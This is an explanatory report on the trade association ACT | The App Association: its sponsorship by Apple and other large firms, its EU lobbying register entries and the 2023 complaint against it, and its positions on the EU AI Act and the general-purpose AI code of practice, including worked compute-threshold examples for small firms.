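# ACT | The App Association and the EU AI Act

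## Who ACT represents, who pays for it and what the EU register shows

ACT | The App Association is a technology trade association with offices in Washington and Brussels. It lobbies governments on behalf of small software companies, which join for free, and is funded by sponsorship from other companies, most of them much larger. Apple supplied more than half of that sponsorship in 2020. In Brussels, ACT has worked on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act since the consultation that preceded the bill, and it also works on app stores, patents and privacy. In its 2026 material, the group has returned to its original name, the Association for Competitive Technology.

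That name dates from 1998. SourceWatch's *Association for Competitive Technology*, a wiki entry on the group, traces its founding to the US antitrust case then under way against Microsoft. ACT's first website gave a broader account, in which unnamed technology executives discovered that policymakers in Washington were debating antitrust, encryption and broadband without them. When Microsoft appealed against a court order to break it up, ACT filed a brief supporting the company. WilmerHale's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Microsoft Corporation*, a notice from ACT's lawyers, describes it as the only such brief that Microsoft designated for the appeal. In *Testimony of Mr. Jonathan Zuck*, Zuck (2001), then ACT's president, told a US Senate committee that the group represented "the full spectrum of technology firms". In 2006 it still counted Microsoft and eBay as members, though it described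 most of its members as small or mid-size.

Large companies can no longer join ACT and can only sponsor it. According to ACT's FAQ, a firm qualifies for membership if it falls under either the US small-business limit for its industry or the OECD's 250-employee limit, whichever is more generous. ACT's example is a custom programming company with $35 million in annual revenue, which exceeds the US limit of $34 million but still qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff. EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) more tightly, requiring fewer than 250 staff and also setting a ceiling on turnover or assets. An ACT member could therefore in principle be too large for the AI Act's SME concessions, though few app developers are likely to come near either limit.

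### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, or built into already regulated products such as medical devices. Lighter disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes, and the Act places few duties on most other AI software. The main burden for a high-risk system falls on the provider, the firm that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and, before sale, complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider may do this check itself in some cases, but an outside body must do it in others. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models,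 such as large language models, have their own chapter. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms can develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision before launch.

EU commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton presented the proposal in April 2021. It contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Council, where national governments sit, settled its position in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. According to CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a statement from a trade association of larger technology firms, the European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council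 and Commission, opened the same day. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages over the following years.

### Sponsors and members

Most of what outsiders know about ACT's money comes from a Bloomberg investigation of 19 September 2022. The fullest account of ACT's reply is in Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers* ("astroturf" means a fake grassroots campaign). ACT's sponsorship revenue in 2020 was an estimated $9 million. ACT confirmed that Apple had contributed more than half of it but gave no exact figure. Bloomberg's sources put Apple's share far above 50%. ACT declined to discuss later years until its tax filings were public, so its confirmation covers only 2020 sponsorship.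 Later claims that Apple funds most of ACT rely on the assumption that its share stayed above half.

In response, ACT told Gizmodo that Apple was a sponsor, not a member, and that members had set the agenda since 1998. Its executives also told Bloomberg that they took no direction on policy from Apple, their largest funder, but did take its views into account. ACT similarly says in its published answers that it passes members' priorities on to sponsors and keeps "an open line of communication" with both.

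The membership model makes this hard to settle from outside. Members pay nothing, and ACT's *Who We Are* names Amazon, Apple, Continental, Intel, Verisign and Verizon among the sponsors that make free membership possible. ACT loses no income if a developer who dislikes its line leaves, but losing a sponsor the size of Apple would have removed most of the sponsorship income in its 2020 budget. That is a reason for caution about any ACT position that suits its sponsors, though it does not prove that a sponsor wrote the position.

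Critics point to cases where Apple's interests seem to differ from developers'. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Apple v. Pepper* that iPhone owners who buy apps are Apple's direct customers and can sue it over prices. ACT's president, Morgan Reed, said the group was "extremely disappointed" with the ruling. Krista Brown of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, told Gizmodo that ACT had taken several positions that fitted Apple's agenda and hurt the developers it claimed to represent.

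ACT's *Policy Priorities for Startups, Scaleups, & SMEs* (2026) offers a reason why a small developer might side with a large app store. It argues that an unknown company benefits from customers' trust in the store, while the app makers that most want to break up the stores' bundled services are big brands that no longer need that help. Some small developers may well believe this. Apple would also want them to make this argument, and their agreement with Apple cannot show whether it started with them or with Apple.

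ACT does have real member companies, however much influence they hold within the organisation. It brought 22 founders and startup leaders from 19 of them to Brussels in February 2026, according to ACT's *Annual Global App Economy Conference Shares Top SME Tech Policy Priorities* (2026), and named all 19 companies. At least five, including the Austrian firm Lucid Circus and the Romanian firm Rhuna, had also appeared in ACT's *Global App Economy Conference* (2025), a report on the previous year's visit. In that report, Faizan Alam, the chief executive of REMODID, said his company used AI for marketing, sales and drafting proposals and could not pay teams of lawyers to read long legal texts. His complaint is plausible for a small firm, but the views of a few dozen volunteers cannot establish those of the more than 5,000 companies ACT has claimed to represent.

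### The Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that lobby its institutions. ACT first registered on 16 July 2010. A copy of its April 2024 entry is available on LobbyFacts, a website run by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that republishes register data. In that entry, ACT declared between €100,000 and €199,999 in EU lobbying costs for 2023. It listed four lobbyists, one working half time, two quarter time and one a tenth of full time, equivalent to 1.1 full-time posts. It also paid a consultancy, Lighthouse Europe, between €50,000 and €99,999. If the declared total includes those fees, they made up at least a quarter of it.

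ACT's EU lobbying operation was small by Brussels standards and relative to the group's income. Its declared EU lobbying spending was less than €200,000 in 2023, compared with $9 million in sponsorship income in 2020. Its entry in the EU register gives a Brussels address for both its head office and its EU office, although the group began in Washington and still works from there. Such entries are common. *Who really has the EU's ear?*, by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found Google registered in Ireland and the Chinese carmaker BYD in the Netherlands.

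Under the heading for the main EU files it targets, ACT listed twelve subjects, with "Artificial Intelligence" first. It did not name the AI Act. The entry therefore confirms an interest in AI without showing how much of the 1.1 posts went into the bill. The record of high-level meetings is more specific, and AI is missing from it. LobbyFacts lists nine meetings between ACT and the upper ranks of the Commission since November 2014:

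| Date | Commissioner whose staff attended | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2015 | Günther Oettinger | Intellectual property task force |
| 10 November 2017 | Elżbieta Bieńkowska | Standard-essential patents |
| 26 October 2018 | Andrus Ansip | Standard-essential patents |
| 17 February 2020 | Margrethe Vestager | Platform policy |
| 12 June 2020 | Thierry Breton | Digital Services Act |
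| 6 October 2020 | Margrethe Vestager | Digital Markets Act |
| 21 April 2022 | Valdis Dombrovskis | World Trade Organization matters |
| 8 September 2022 | Margrethe Vestager | Rules for mobile phones and tablets |
| 8 September 2022 | Margrethe Vestager | "Digital policies" |

The nine meetings were mainly about patents and platforms. (A standard-essential patent covers technology that a product must use to follow a technical standard such as 5G.) Only three took place after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Only the last entry might refer to a discussion of the Act, since Vestager had presented the bill and "digital policies" could mean anything in her portfolio, but the entry is too brief to tell.

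During the negotiation of the AI Act, the list also covered only commissioners, members of their private offices and the directors-general who head departments. The officials who draft articles and answer technical questions usually rank lower, and the Commission did not routinely publish their meetings with lobbyists. It widened the duty to publish meetings in January 2025, five months after the Act entered into force. Euronews (2025) reported that this raised the number of officials covered from about 400 to around 1,500.

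Parliament had a similar gap. In the 2019–2024 term, only some Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had to declare their meetings with lobbyists, according to Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*: the rapporteurs, who steer a bill through Parliament, the shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups, and the committee chairs. All MEPs and their assistants must now do so. Even under the old rule, Corporate Europe Observatory counted at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the AI Act, in a text that PYMNTS carried. According to the same text, no data on lobby meetings in the Council was available. An association could have lobbied national governments throughout the negotiation without leaving an entry anywhere.

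Individual MEPs' declarations are easier to check for the period after 2024. Michael McNamara, the Irish member who became a rapporteur for the 2026 amendments to the Act, declared 187 meetings between September 2024 and May 2026. None names ACT in the copy on MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026), though two rows give no organisation's name. The meetings he listed under the amendments include some with Adobe, IBM, OpenAI and several trade associations. Axel Voss, a German conservative who was a shadow rapporteur on the same file, declared no meeting with ACT from late October 2024 to November 2025, according to MP of the Week's *Axel VOSS* (2026). He took up the file only in February 2026, so his record is weak evidence about lobbying on the amendments. Neither list covers the years when Parliament negotiated the original law.

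ACT's own reports show how much contact can happen outside these lists. For its 2025 visit, ACT counted 40 meetings with policymakers, where the AI Act was among the topics: 27 in Parliament, 10 in the Commission and 3 with national intellectual property attachés. By ACT's account, staff of the Commission's digital department asked members to help shape the Act's planned "Service Desk", a help point for companies, and Dombrovskis's office promised to review amendments aimed at SMEs. ACT made these claims about its own success in a brochure for members and sponsors. Still, the count of meetings is credible enough, and it is higher than the total on the high-level list since 2014. ACT's *Europe’s Tech SMEs discuss what they need to thrive* describes another event, where an MEP, Niels Flemming Hansen, and two officials from the Commission's research department joined a discussion that included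 the Act's implementation.

### The 2023 complaint

In July 2023, about a month into the trilogue on the AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl filed a complaint against ACT with the register's secretariat. Corporate Europe Observatory accused ACT of concealing its membership and misleading lawmakers about whose interests it represented. The two groups asked the secretariat to remove ACT from the register, which would have limited its access to Parliament and to Commission officials.

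The complainants also objected to the rules themselves. Verena Leyendecker of LobbyControl objected that groups like ACT could deal with the EU institutions "without having to disclose their funding", and wanted business associations to be required to declare it. ACT's entry for 2023 shows no major contributions. By the complainants' own account of the rules, Apple's absence from the entry was not a breach, so their case had to rest on what ACT said about its members and the interests it served. The entry was weak on this point, because ACT claimed thousands of members but as late as April 2024 the entry still read "None declared" under member organisations.

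ACT says it protects its members' privacy by naming them only with their consent, to shield them from unwanted attention or attacks by opponents of its policies. That may be a fair reason not to publish a full list, but it means lawmakers have to take ACT's word for the size of its membership. A public list of the members who do consent would have met much of the objection, and ACT seems to have moved towards one later. ip fray's *Apple/Google/Amazon lobbying front takes astroturfing to new level of deception* (2025), a hostile commentary from a patent news site, reports that a later version of the register entry listed 488 companies. If that number is right, ACT began to declare members between April 2024 and late 2025. Whether the complaint prompted the change is unknown.

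The complaint's formal outcome is also unclear, but ACT stayed on the register. Two of its representatives, including its chairman, Mike Sax, received new passes to the Parliament in October 2023, three months after the request for a ban and while the trilogue was still under way. ACT (2025) gave the same registration number in a filing to the Commission in October 2025.

As evidence that ACT served Apple, the complainants cited LobbyControl's research on the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restrains the largest online platforms, and ACT's interventions in antitrust cases. Apple had a stake in both because they threatened its control of the App Store. The research does not cover the AI Act, so its finding does not automatically apply there. ACT has since linked the Digital Markets Act to AI, warning in its 2026 priorities that uncertainty over the law could delay the AI tools that platforms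 offer to small developers.

The interests of ACT's sponsors and members could diverge over how the AI Act treats general-purpose models. A small app maker usually builds on a model that another company trained, so it benefits when duties stay with the model's developer. Large developers had the opposite incentive. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes an intense campaign by the biggest technology companies to shift responsibility for compliance to the "downstream deployers" of their models. Apple and Amazon both develop such models, and ACT later argued against heavier duties for large developers.

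## 2020 to 2024: what ACT asked for and what the law says

ACT gave the Commission its views on AI rules ten months before the Commission proposed a bill. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for discussion, and opened an online questionnaire about it. ACT replied on 9 June. The form allowed only 500 characters for each written answer, so ACT's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives short positions with little supporting argument.

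The Commission asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. ACT replied that this depended on the definition. It accepted that some applications might need stricter rules, but objected that it was unclear who would decide which ones were high-risk, or how. It also said the assessment "lacks nuance". In ACT's view, the risk comes from how people use an AI system's output, and in what context. On that reasoning, a program that scores job applicants is more dangerous if a manager rejects people based on their scores than if the manager barely looks at the scores.

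The White Paper was already close to this position. It proposed to treat an application as high-risk if both its sector and how it was used made significant risks likely. ACT wanted to give more weight to the human decision at the end. That is reasonable but hard to turn into a law for developers, because a developer has to know before sale whether the rules apply and cannot foresee what each customer will do with the scores.

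ACT also opposed a voluntary label for AI systems outside the high-risk group. It argued that labelling was premature, because the technology would change before any scheme took effect, and unfair to firms that could not afford to earn a label on top of complying with the law. The 2021 proposal contained no such label. It only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for low-risk systems, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. ACT preferred a common European liability framework to changes in each country's rules, but the AI Act leaves liability to other laws.

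ACT's written requests for small firms were modest. It wanted the EU's digital innovation hubs, which help companies adopt new technology, to explain how to get EU funding and offer guides on complying with regulation. It did not mention sandboxes, cheaper conformity assessments or lower fines, all of which are now in the Act.

### The gap from 2021 to 2023

Web searches found no ACT submission on the April 2021 proposal and no ACT statement during the trilogue, though the Commission's feedback portal may still hold a submission. ACT was working on AI at the time. In August 2021 it sent *Comments of ACT* (2021) to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was planning a framework for managing AI risks. ACT later described itself as a key player in the AI debate "for several years", but did not say what it had asked EU negotiators to change.

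ACT's known positions on the AI Act come from before the bill and after the deal, which leaves a gap in the years when the text changed most. The positions it published after the deal cannot have shaped it. Other associations left a fuller record of their lobbying, much of it about general-purpose models.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal borrowed its structure from EU product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of its wording to a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. Under this approach, the duties attached to a system depend on its "intended purpose". The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Unlike a hiring tool, a language model that can write emails, sort CVs and produce code has no obvious intended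 purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2021 that a vendor could therefore try to avoid the ban on manipulative AI by selling a general-purpose system for customers to reconfigure.

During 2022 the Council and Parliament considered bringing these systems into the law. Ten associations led by BSA, which represents business software companies, asked them not to. They argued in a joint statement on 27 September that the change would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI (BSA, 2022). They also expected it to harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe. BSA's announcement does not name the other nine associations, so it does not show whether ACT was one of them.

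The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says it represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, took the opposite side in October. According to its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, small firms cannot afford to train the most advanced models, so they use them through online interfaces run by a handful of large companies. The paper argued that if the law put the duties on these customers, they would at best face high costs and at worst be unable to comply, because they have no access to the training data and cannot check how the developer managed risks or quality. DIGITAL SME wanted developers of cutting-edge models to make those models conform to EU requirements "as much as possible" before sale.

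BSA's objection is persuasive against putting every general-purpose model under the full high-risk regime, because developers would have had to manage the risks of uses they had never heard of, most of them harmless. But even if the models had been left out, a start-up that built a hiring tool on another company's model would still have been the provider of a high-risk system, and would still have had to account for data it had never seen.

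DIGITAL SME was right about that problem, but its remedy could solve only part of it. A model developer can describe its training data and test general performance, but it cannot show that a particular hiring tool treats applicants fairly, because that also depends on how the start-up designs the tool. Some of the burden would therefore fall on the start-up under any rule. Most small firms that use a language model are also unlikely to be building anything high-risk, so they would have had few obligations either way.

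DIGITAL SME also had a rivalry to pursue. It warned MEPs that large technology companies were using "shell organisations" to pose as representatives of start-ups and SMEs, and said that Big Tech lobbying groups were trying to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. It named no organisation in that text, so the text is not evidence that ACT took part in this lobbying.

Industry's requests became more specific in 2023. The news agency Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* on a paper that urged Parliament to stay close to the original proposal. On 29 September around fifteen associations published *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), a letter from DOT Europe, which represents internet companies. The associations wanted negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and avoid strict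 requirements for general-purpose systems. They also wanted developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses of their systems or limit their liability for what third parties did with them. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) names only CCIA and BSA among the signatories, and ACT's position on this letter is also unknown.

Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* objected to this opt-out for developers, arguing that a company should not be able to shed responsibility for its model with a standard legal disclaimer that rules out high-risk use, as the Council's position would have allowed. The objection is strong, because a disclaimer is easy to write and gives the customer none of the missing information.

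By November the dispute had reached national governments. Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). On 27 November CCIA Europe, BSA, DOT Europe, the Developers Alliance, eco and ITI sent another letter. They opposed new copyright requirements for training data and criticised plans to single out "highly capable" models using criteria that they said had no clear link to risk. ACT did not sign this letter, but that is weak evidence of its views, since an association can stay off a letter for many reasons.

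The same letter called for a formal way for model developers to pass information to the companies that use their models. *AI Act trilogues NTA leaders statement* (2023), from another industry federation, DIGITALEUROPE, likewise called for the rules to focus on sharing information and supporting compliance. On this narrower point, the big companies' associations and DIGITAL SME held similar positions, and the final law took the same approach. Article 53 requires GPAI providers to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' limits and meet their own duties. The article has an exemption for open-source models, but none for developers that forbid high-risk use.

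The law also adopted the separate tier that the November letter had opposed. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. DIGITAL SME welcomed the December 2023 deal largely because of this tier. It thought the threshold probably covered only three companies at the time, all American, and that small firms could build on their models with more legal certainty.

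### ACT's assessment of the finished law

ACT assessed the Act in a blog post that mentions its "recent finalisation", which places the post in 2024. ACT called the SME measures "a step in the right direction", singling out priority access to sandboxes, training and advice for small firms, and lower fees for conformity assessments. It also approved of the risk-based approach and the single set of rules across the EU. It added that those best able to reduce a risk, given their knowledge and position in the supply chain, should have an incentive to do so.

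ACT did not apply that principle to general-purpose models, but the principle points towards DIGITAL SME's conclusion, because the company that trained a model knows most about its data and faults. ACT worried about the "broad scope" of GPAI and the cost of compliance for SMEs and start-ups. It overstated the basic duties when it wrote that the Act sets transparency and safety standards for all such models. Article 53 covers documentation, information for customers and copyright, while the safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. A small firm that only builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under Article 53.

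On copyright, ACT disagreed with the associations behind the November letter. It welcomed the new transparency requirements for training data because its members need protection for their own creative work. But it overstated those requirements when it said that the Act aims to inform creators when a developer uses their material. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, which may not show whether an individual app maker's code or images were included.

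ACT also worried about how the law would work in practice. It wanted clear definitions of high-risk AI and feared that regulators would interpret them too broadly. It said that deployers of high-risk systems did not know how much they would have to disclose, and that reporting on models trained in-house could reveal trade secrets. The Act offers some protection for trade secrets. For example, GPAI providers give their technical documentation to authorities on request, under confidentiality rules, and do not have to publish it.

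The complaint about overlapping laws is easier to support. ACT said small businesses struggle to see how the AI Act fits with copyright law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For example, whether a system can escape the high-risk category may depend on whether it "profiles" people, and the Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. A developer may therefore have to interpret the GDPR to find out whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

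### Requests, proposal and final text

The table sets ACT's positions from 2020 and 2024 beside the Commission's proposal and the original 2024 law.

| Subject | ACT's position | 2021 proposal | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk classification | 2020: risk depends on how people use the output; the test lacks nuance | All uses listed in Annex III are high-risk | Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people |
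| SME support and assessment fees | 2020: wanted compliance guides and funding advice. 2024: welcomed training, advice and lower fees | Article 55: awareness-raising, an advice channel and fees reduced by size | Article 62 keeps these and adds training, templates, an information platform and help with joining standards work |
| Sandboxes | 2020: no written request. 2024: welcomed priority access | Optional for member states; small providers get priority | Articles 57 and 58: every member state must set one up or join one; access is mostly free for SMEs, which keep their priority |
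| Fines for SMEs | No written request in 2020; not mentioned in 2024 | Same ceilings as for large firms, though authorities must consider small providers' interests | Article 99(6): the lower of two ceilings applies |
| General-purpose models | 2020: no written position. 2024: scope too broad, costly for SMEs | No separate duties | Articles 51 to 55: basic duties for all providers, more for models with systemic risk |

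Nearly all the SME measures that ACT praised in 2024 were in the original bill of April 2021, so later lobbying cannot have put them there. Article 55 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) gave small providers priority access to sandboxes. It also provided for awareness-raising, a channel for advice where appropriate, and assessment fees scaled to a firm's size. ACT's request for compliance guides in 2020 predates the proposal and resembles part of Article 55, but EU policy for small firms routinely includes such help.

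Some provisions of Article 62 were added later, including the duty to help SMEs take part in writing technical standards. Another association, DIGITAL SME, had raised this problem publicly while the text could still be changed. *European AI Act*, its response to the 2021 proposal, objected that the law gave great responsibility to standards bodies in which SMEs were under-represented. This does not prove that DIGITAL SME obtained the change.

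The support is also limited. Lower fees help only when an outside body carries out the conformity assessment, but the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system can normally do the assessment itself. Its main costs are staff time and legal advice, which Article 62 does not reduce. SMEs get priority access to sandboxes only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU, so an American ACT member that sells into Europe without one would not qualify.

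ACT hoped that sandboxes would let small firms test products "without the usual red tape", but a firm must meet entry criteria and agree a written plan with the regulator. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, based on financial technology, that extra administrative work and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits. The biggest change from the 2021 text is that member states must now set up sandboxes. The original deadline was August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed it by a year.

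High-risk classification is where the final text comes closest to ACT's 2020 argument. Under Article 6, a system on the Annex III list can escape the category if it does not pose a significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
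- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that puts job applications into a standard format could qualify, but one that ranks candidates by predicted performance could not, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk. This applies even if the manager ignores the ranking, so the law does not fully adopt ACT's view that risk depends on how the output is used. In October 2023 DOT Europe asked negotiators to count profiling as high-risk only where it had significant legal effects on individuals, but they kept the broader rule.

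ACT also asked in 2020 who decides. Under Article 6, the provider makes the first judgement, records its reasons and registers the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still a draft in May. ACT's worry about unclear definitions therefore had some basis, although postponed start dates have since given firms more time.

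The change in fines may be worth more to a small company than any of the support measures, but ACT's assessment does not mention it. The 2021 proposal set a top fine of €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU's New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The final law raised the top fine to €35 million or 7%, but under Article 99 an SME faces whichever figure is lower. For a firm with €2 million in turnover, the maximum is €140,000 instead of €35 million for using a banned practice, and €60,000 instead of €15 million for breaching a high-risk provider's duties.

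That concession does not extend to providers of general-purpose models. Article 101 sets their maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower ceiling for SMEs. The Commission must take proportionality into account, so a ruinous fine for a tiny developer is unlikely. But the same €2 million firm would face a legal maximum 250 times higher as a model provider than as the provider of a high-risk system. This is a better reason for small firms to worry about the scope of GPAI than ACT's general cost argument in 2024. It matters only to firms that become model providers, but ACT argued in *ACT Comment re EU EC AI Office re GPAI Guidelines* (2025) that SMEs could not rule that out.

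## 2024 to 2025: the code of practice and guidelines for general-purpose AI

The 2024 Act left much about general-purpose AI to later documents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, oversaw the drafting. The Commission separately wrote guidelines on which companies count as providers and set up a scientific panel to advise on the models' risks. ACT responded to consultations on the code, the guidelines and the panel.

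ACT began by commenting on the scientific panel on 15 November 2024. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead the Commission to put the model's developer under the heavier duties for systemic risk. ACT's *Consultation on implementing regulation establishing a scientific panel of independent experts* (2024) approved of the strict selection criteria and asked for clarification that the panel would include experts from different levels of industry, particularly SMEs. Experience of working with a small firm's budget could help with practical guidance, but it has little bearing on whether a model is dangerous. Article 68 of the Act also requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, which would rule out many of the founders ACT represents.

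Two weeks later, ACT's Brussels office answered a survey on the first draft of the code. ACT's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) repeatedly asks that developers be required to assess only risks that are foreseeable and related to the AI's intended use. That limit is hard to apply to a language model. A developer can foresee that criminals will ask its chatbot for help with malware, but could argue that this is unrelated to the intended use.

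ACT also wanted templates for SMEs and a statement that independent audits were not compulsory. It asked the drafters to delete Measure 14, under which developers would describe in advance the conditions for going ahead with a model or holding it back. It argued that no firm could list every such condition. ACT still expected the measures as a whole to improve safety, but with high compliance costs.

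### The May 2025 submission

The third draft of the code appeared in March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The next month the Commission opened a consultation on its separate guidelines. According to the copy published by Open Future (2025), these would explain what counts as a general-purpose model, who its provider is and how to estimate the computing power used to train it. ACT replied on the last day, 22 May, and devoted most of its ten pages to the third draft of the code. It called both documents "guidelines", so it may have confused them, or it may have wanted a last chance to comment on the code.

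The European Commission had proposed to treat models as general-purpose if their training took more than about 10^22 operations, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. This threshold mattered to small developers, but ACT did not mention it. The Commission raised it tenfold anyway, to 10^23, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission explained that several of its smaller reference models came from academics and non-profits, who had trained them only for research.

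Two policy lawyers at ACT's Washington address signed the submission, whereas Brussels staff had handled the panel comments and the survey. This suggests that the American office took the lead, but it is not evidence that a sponsor was involved.

### Evaluation standards for small firms

ACT's most detailed complaint on behalf of SMEs concerned Measure II.4.5 of the third draft, which ACT said required developers to test their models to a standard comparable to work in leading scientific journals or at major machine-learning conferences. An SME that lacked the money or expertise could do less, but only after notifying the AI Office and agreeing an alternative with it. ACT objected that small firms have no lawyers to spare for such negotiations, that the draft gave no example of an acceptable alternative, and that case-by-case decisions could be unpredictable. ACT had made the same points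 in nearly the same words in a blog post that spring, which asked for templates, guidance tiered by company size and predictable timelines at the AI Office.

The request for timelines was sensible, since a start-up could not plan its tests or launch while waiting for the AI Office. But the measure was in the part of the code for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all GPAI providers and 16 more only for providers of systemic-risk models. ACT obscured this distinction when it complained in its blog post that smaller actors were "effectively held to the same standards as major developers".

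Very few SMEs could train a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost seven million hours to reach that total. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $14 million, before salaries, data and failed attempts. An ordinary app maker could not afford this, but a well-funded laboratory might, and it could still count as an SME if it had fewer than 250 staff and little revenue.

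The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, whatever their size, according to their statement accompanying the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep it up to date.

ACT had a stronger case when it argued that SMEs might become providers of ordinary general-purpose models. By the same calculation, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which some small firms can afford. As providers, they would have the basic duties but none of the 16 extra commitments.

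The final code, published on 10 July 2025, eased some requirements for the few SMEs with systemic-risk models. They can put less detail in their safety reports and ask the AI Office for help giving outside evaluators the required access. They can also make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk, where a larger company would normally need a committee. ACT had asked in 2024 for the committees to be removed entirely. Every signatory must still carry out "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations.

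It is hard to credit ACT with these concessions. The 2024 survey form already included questions about whether the rule on board committees should vary with a provider's size and what a standard documentation template could look like, so the drafters were considering both ideas before they read ACT's answers. They also had input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

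### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many more small firms will fine-tune a model, that is, train an existing one further on their own data. The third draft limited the duties of these downstream modifiers to the extent of their modifications, and ACT asked how that could work in practice. Fine-tuning changes the internal numbers that produce all of a model's answers. If a fine-tuned chatbot gives bad medical advice, the firm may not be able to tell whether its fine-tuning caused the fault or the original model already had it, especially if the firm has never seen the original training data.

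ACT was right that nobody can neatly divide a model's behaviour in this way. The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem for most firms by not treating them as providers. A firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

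Suppose a firm with ten employees wants a model to answer customers' questions about its accounting app. It downloads one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which another company trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and token:

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations
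- One third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 operations
- Fine-tuning on 150 million tokens of support records: 6 × 8 billion × 150 million = 7.2 × 10^18 operations

The firm would have to do about 33,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. That would take 5 trillion tokens, far more text than its support records could contain. At the prices assumed earlier, its fine-tuning costs about $10 in computing, while reaching the threshold would cost about $330,000. If the firm did not know how much compute was used to train the original model and could not estimate it, the Commission would instead set the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, still about 4,600 times the compute the firm used.

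In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Those that do need to document only their own changes and the data they added, and their copyright duties cover only that data. This largely answers ACT's question, because a modifier does not have to account for the whole model.

The answer does not extend to models with systemic risk. A firm that modifies one of these beyond the threshold takes on the full duties, including assessing dangers that may come from training it had no part in. Hardly any SME will do this soon, since the fallback threshold for such models is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. But the Commission expects that more modifiers may qualify as providers over time, and it may change its approach. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

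A small firm can become a provider by accident more easily in another way, which ACT did not raise. A developer may release a model outside the EU and clearly rule out its use there. If an app maker then builds that model into a product it sells in the EU, the Commission treats the app maker as the model's provider, even if it has trained nothing. For most ACT members, checking a model's licence is probably more important than counting training operations.

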